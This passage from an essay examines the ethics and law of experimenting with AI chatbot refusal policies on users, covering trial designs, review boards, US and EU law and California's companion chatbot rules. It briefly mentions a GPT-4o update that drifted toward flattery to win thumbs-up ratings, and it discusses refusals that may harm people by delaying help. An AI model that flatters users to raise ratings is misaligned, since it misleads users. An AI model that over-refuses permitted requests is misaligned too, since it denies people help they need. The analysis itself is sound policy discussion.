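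Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians who had the aid made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards, so the study is stronger evidence of better decisions than of better health.

A Kenyan ethics committee approved the study. For clinicians without the aid, the software still ran in the background, so it sometimes flagged a mistake when nobody treating the patient could see the flag. This is the moral problem with shadow tests, although those patients got the same care they would have had without the study.

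The AI advised only clinicians, who could ignore it. A company could test answers about painkillers in the same way by giving an AI aid to half the staff of a poison helpline and measuring how quickly and accurately they advised callers. A parent who called would talk to a trained person throughout, so the company would learn little about what happens when the chatbot gives a dosage figure to someone alone at home.

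### Giving riskier answers only to professionals

A company can also limit its looser policy to people whose identity and job it has checked, which is called *vetted access*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes a program that gives a less restricted model to certain trusted customers in the life sciences. For a looser policy on medicines, a company might verify doctors, pharmacists and poison line staff.

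Vetted users need full answers for their work, so giving them access is useful even if the company learns nothing from it. They can also spot errors that ordinary users would miss. If a pharmacist reports that the chatbot's figure ignores liver disease, the company can correct it before anyone else relies on it.

But the parent may not know what to do with a dangerous dose, as a pharmacist does. A group of working pharmacists might also include hardly anyone in crisis, so even 30,000 answers to them without an overdose would put an upper limit on the risk only for people like them.

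Vetting also excludes some people with good reasons to ask, such as a toddler's parent who has no licence to show and no time for an identity check.

### Weighing what a test teaches against the harm it does

Companies therefore have several ways to study refusals, which differ in how much they teach and how much harm they risk. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, propose comparing such options by a single score:

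score = E(information gained) − sum over values j of wⱼ × E(harm to value j) − E(cost).

E is the expected amount, because nobody knows the results in advance. The values include privacy, fairness and avoiding injury, and each value's weight wⱼ is how much it matters. The company picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose 10 million people a month ask the painkiller question and the company now refuses them all. It thinks there is an 80% chance that answering would add 1,000 serious harms a month, and a 20% chance that it would prevent 500. Without more evidence, it should keep refusing. A trial that showed for certain which is true would have a 20% chance of leading the company to start answering and prevent 500 harms a month, an average of 0.2 × 500 = 100 harms prevented a month. If the trial harms 24 extra people when answering is dangerous, its expected harm is 0.8 × 24, or about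 19 people.

The trial scores well after only a month, and its score rises the longer the company keeps the new policy. With so many future users, almost any trial that might improve a policy will score well on a formula of this kind. Like the regret formulas, it leaves out consent unless the company gives consent a weight, and the company can't use the formula to work out how large that weight should be.

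Gupta and colleagues want teams to notice harms that they would otherwise leave out, though they don't claim to have found the right way to choose. They discuss how averages can hide these harms. For example, of 130 medical AI devices that the FDA had approved, 93 had no reported assessment at more than one site, so nobody could be sure they worked equally well for patients elsewhere.

The framework also helps screen out pointless trials. If the company would keep refusing whatever a trial found, the results would have no value and could not justify any harm.

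### Whom American research law covers

The Common Rule covers research that the US government conducts or funds. It normally doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own tests, even if a university would reject those tests as too risky. Working with a university doesn't always change this, as Koko's trials showed. Companies can also argue that a test meant only to improve a product isn't research under the rule, which defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

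The FDA's rules on clinical investigations don't depend on who funds the study. They could apply if a company tested a chatbot as a medical device, roughly a product intended to diagnose or treat disease. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state such as Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's AI is a device and, if so, whether the FDA cleared it.

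A few states go further than the federal rules. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone conducting research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal protections, whoever pays for it. In 2014, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued to the state's attorney general that Facebook and OkCupid had broken this law. The state brought no case, so it is still unclear whether the law covers a company's A/B tests.

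Two US senators, Mark Warner and Deb Fischer, introduced the DETOUR Act in 2019. Supporters have since reintroduced it, but Congress has not passed it. The act would bar online services with more than 100 million users a month from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without informed consent, and agreeing to general terms of service would not count as consent. These services would also need an independent review board and would have to tell users regularly about the experiments.

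A test of refusals would probably fall under the DETOUR Act's definition of an experiment, since it studies how users behave. Many harmless tests would too, such as comparing two messages that refer users to a poison helpline. Requiring each user's consent for those tests could push companies to change the message for everyone without measuring the result.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) offers states a draft law focused on injury. Its main liability clause would make a company liable if its chatbot injured a user, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. The clause covers injury to users, so a user's poisoned partner might have to rely on other law. Companies would have a strong reason to be careful with trial arms that refuse less, though they might respond by refusing more, because an injury from a refusal is harder to trace. The bill also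 doesn't count agreement to general terms as consent, but its consent rules concern users' data rather than experiments.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under existing law. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. An experiment that secretly gives some users a less restrictive chatbot could meet this definition, since people can't avoid a risk they don't know about. A company could be deceptive if its chatbot cited "my policy" as the reason for a refusal that was actually due to random assignment.

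In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation could reveal records of user tests, but it isn't known to be about such tests.

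The FTC usually acts after a practice has begun. Unlike a review board, it doesn't approve a test beforehand, and an investigation can take years.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems on people in real conditions before putting them on the market. A company must submit a plan to a national authority, and in most cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't object within 30 days. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Article 61 requires informed consent, and participants can leave at any time without giving a reason.

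Article 60 also requires that the company be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. This requirement suits an AI that ranks job applicants, because an employer can reconsider a rejected application, but a company can't make a user forget a dangerous dose that an AI has told them.

These articles probably don't cover most tests of chatbot refusals. They concern systems that aren't yet on the market, and an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk unless its intended purpose is on the Act's list, which includes sorting patients in an emergency. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Until then, companies have less need of Article 60, since its main benefit is that it lets them test a system before it meets those duties.

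### When the control arm is illegal

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers *companion chatbots*, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law, which its attorney general enforces.

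In a trial of crisis messages, an operator that these laws cover can't use the obvious control arm, which gets no message, for users who express suicidal thoughts. It would have to compare two kinds of referral, as Koko did in 2017. Koko's 2022 design, which put the hotline details at the end of an exercise, would be legally riskier.

The laws are less clear about the painkiller question. If a user has said they want to die, telling them a dangerous dose would surely break the California rule. But an anonymous user who asks only for the dose hasn't expressed a suicidal thought, and a court might have to decide whether the answer counts as self-harm content. It can also be unclear whether a general assistant is a companion chatbot.

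These limits can prevent researchers from learning whether the required message works. That seems acceptable to me only if legislators revise the requirement when other evidence improves, since nobody will be able to compare the message with sending no message.

### Review inside the company

Where the law requires no review, a company can set up its own. Polonioli and colleagues recommend a mixed board of employees and outsiders, because a board of only employees would have a conflict of interest and a board of only outsiders might be too slow. They suggest that companies publish the board's deliberations, or at least release them on request. For each test, staff would fill in an "A/B Test Card" with 15 questions, including whether the company could learn the same thing without an experiment and how it obtained consent.

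They also suggest compensating participants in riskier tests with money or access to premium features. Companies would then have to tell people they were in a test, and might run fewer unnecessary ones. In the painkiller trial, though, compensation could tempt people to hide that they are in crisis so they can qualify.

To avoid delays, Polonioli and colleagues would let the internal members approve a test on their own in some circumstances, such as when outside members take longer than an agreed number of months, provided the internal members are unanimous. That may be fine for a new page layout, but it shouldn't apply to a test arm in which the AI refuses less. If the outside members are slow because they have doubts, the company could go ahead without answering them.

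In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a different kind of record, the *reward report*, for systems that learn from feedback. It states what the system is designed to maximize, how its designers measure success, what could go wrong and which alternatives the designers rejected. The designers update the report after release and keep a log of changes. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues also apply the idea to companies whose engineers repeatedly adjust a product in response to user data, even if the adjustments aren't automated.

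A reward report on the GPT-4o update would have had to list thumbs-up ratings as a goal, and a reader might have asked whether flattery would raise them. A report on a test of refusals would show whether the company was counting poisonings or only return visits. Gilbert and colleagues hope that such reports will also help injured people in court by showing what designers knew and chose. But a report can lead to a test being stopped only if someone with the power to stop it reads the report.

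Anthropic and OpenAI now have outside evaluators working inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can publish their findings, but both companies can remove some confidential material, and OpenAI can ask for delays.

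They may come across user experiments in their work, but neither arrangement appears to give them authority to approve or stop one. METR and the others are known mainly for studying what models can do and whether they behave safely, so they would need help from people who know about clinical trials and suicide. The companies could fairly easily amend the agreements to give evaluators a list of all tests that change refusals, and to require a reply to any objection before an arm with looser refusals begins.

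### Cost, delay and captured boards

Companies often object that review would be too slow. Polonioli and colleagues acknowledge that long waits are a well-known barrier to research, and cite a finding that only 6% of review boards had adequate tools for judging internet research. Delay can also hurt users. If the present refusals were causing 1,000 serious harms a month, 3,000 would occur during a three-month review. But nobody knows this before the trial, and if the looser policy is more dangerous, the review may prevent harm on the same scale. A company can reduce the delay by sending only risky tests to the full board. A test comparing two poison line messages that experts would accept for everyone could be approved in a day.

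Cost is a weaker objection for a large company. Twenty years of specialists' time would probably cost a few million dollars, a small sum for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A small company might be unable to pay that and have to rely on volunteers or on results others have published. That is a good reason to require larger companies to publish their results.

The more serious worry is that a board will approve whatever its company wants. Polonioli and colleagues note that Facebook's own reviewers had approved the News Feed study, an arrangement critics compared to leaving a fox to guard a henhouse. Public bodies can have conflicting goals too. Utah Code requires the state's AI office both to study the risks of AI and to encourage its responsible deployment. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) reports that the state also agreed not to enforce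 its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract. An office that invites companies to run pilots and then supervises them may be reluctant to declare a pilot a failure.

Outside members with fixed terms would help a review board, especially if the company couldn't dismiss them and had to publish their objections. But a board can also be too cautious, because it will be blamed if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies. It won't be blamed for blocking a trial that would have shown that refusals were delaying treatment for poisoned children, since nobody will find out about the delays.
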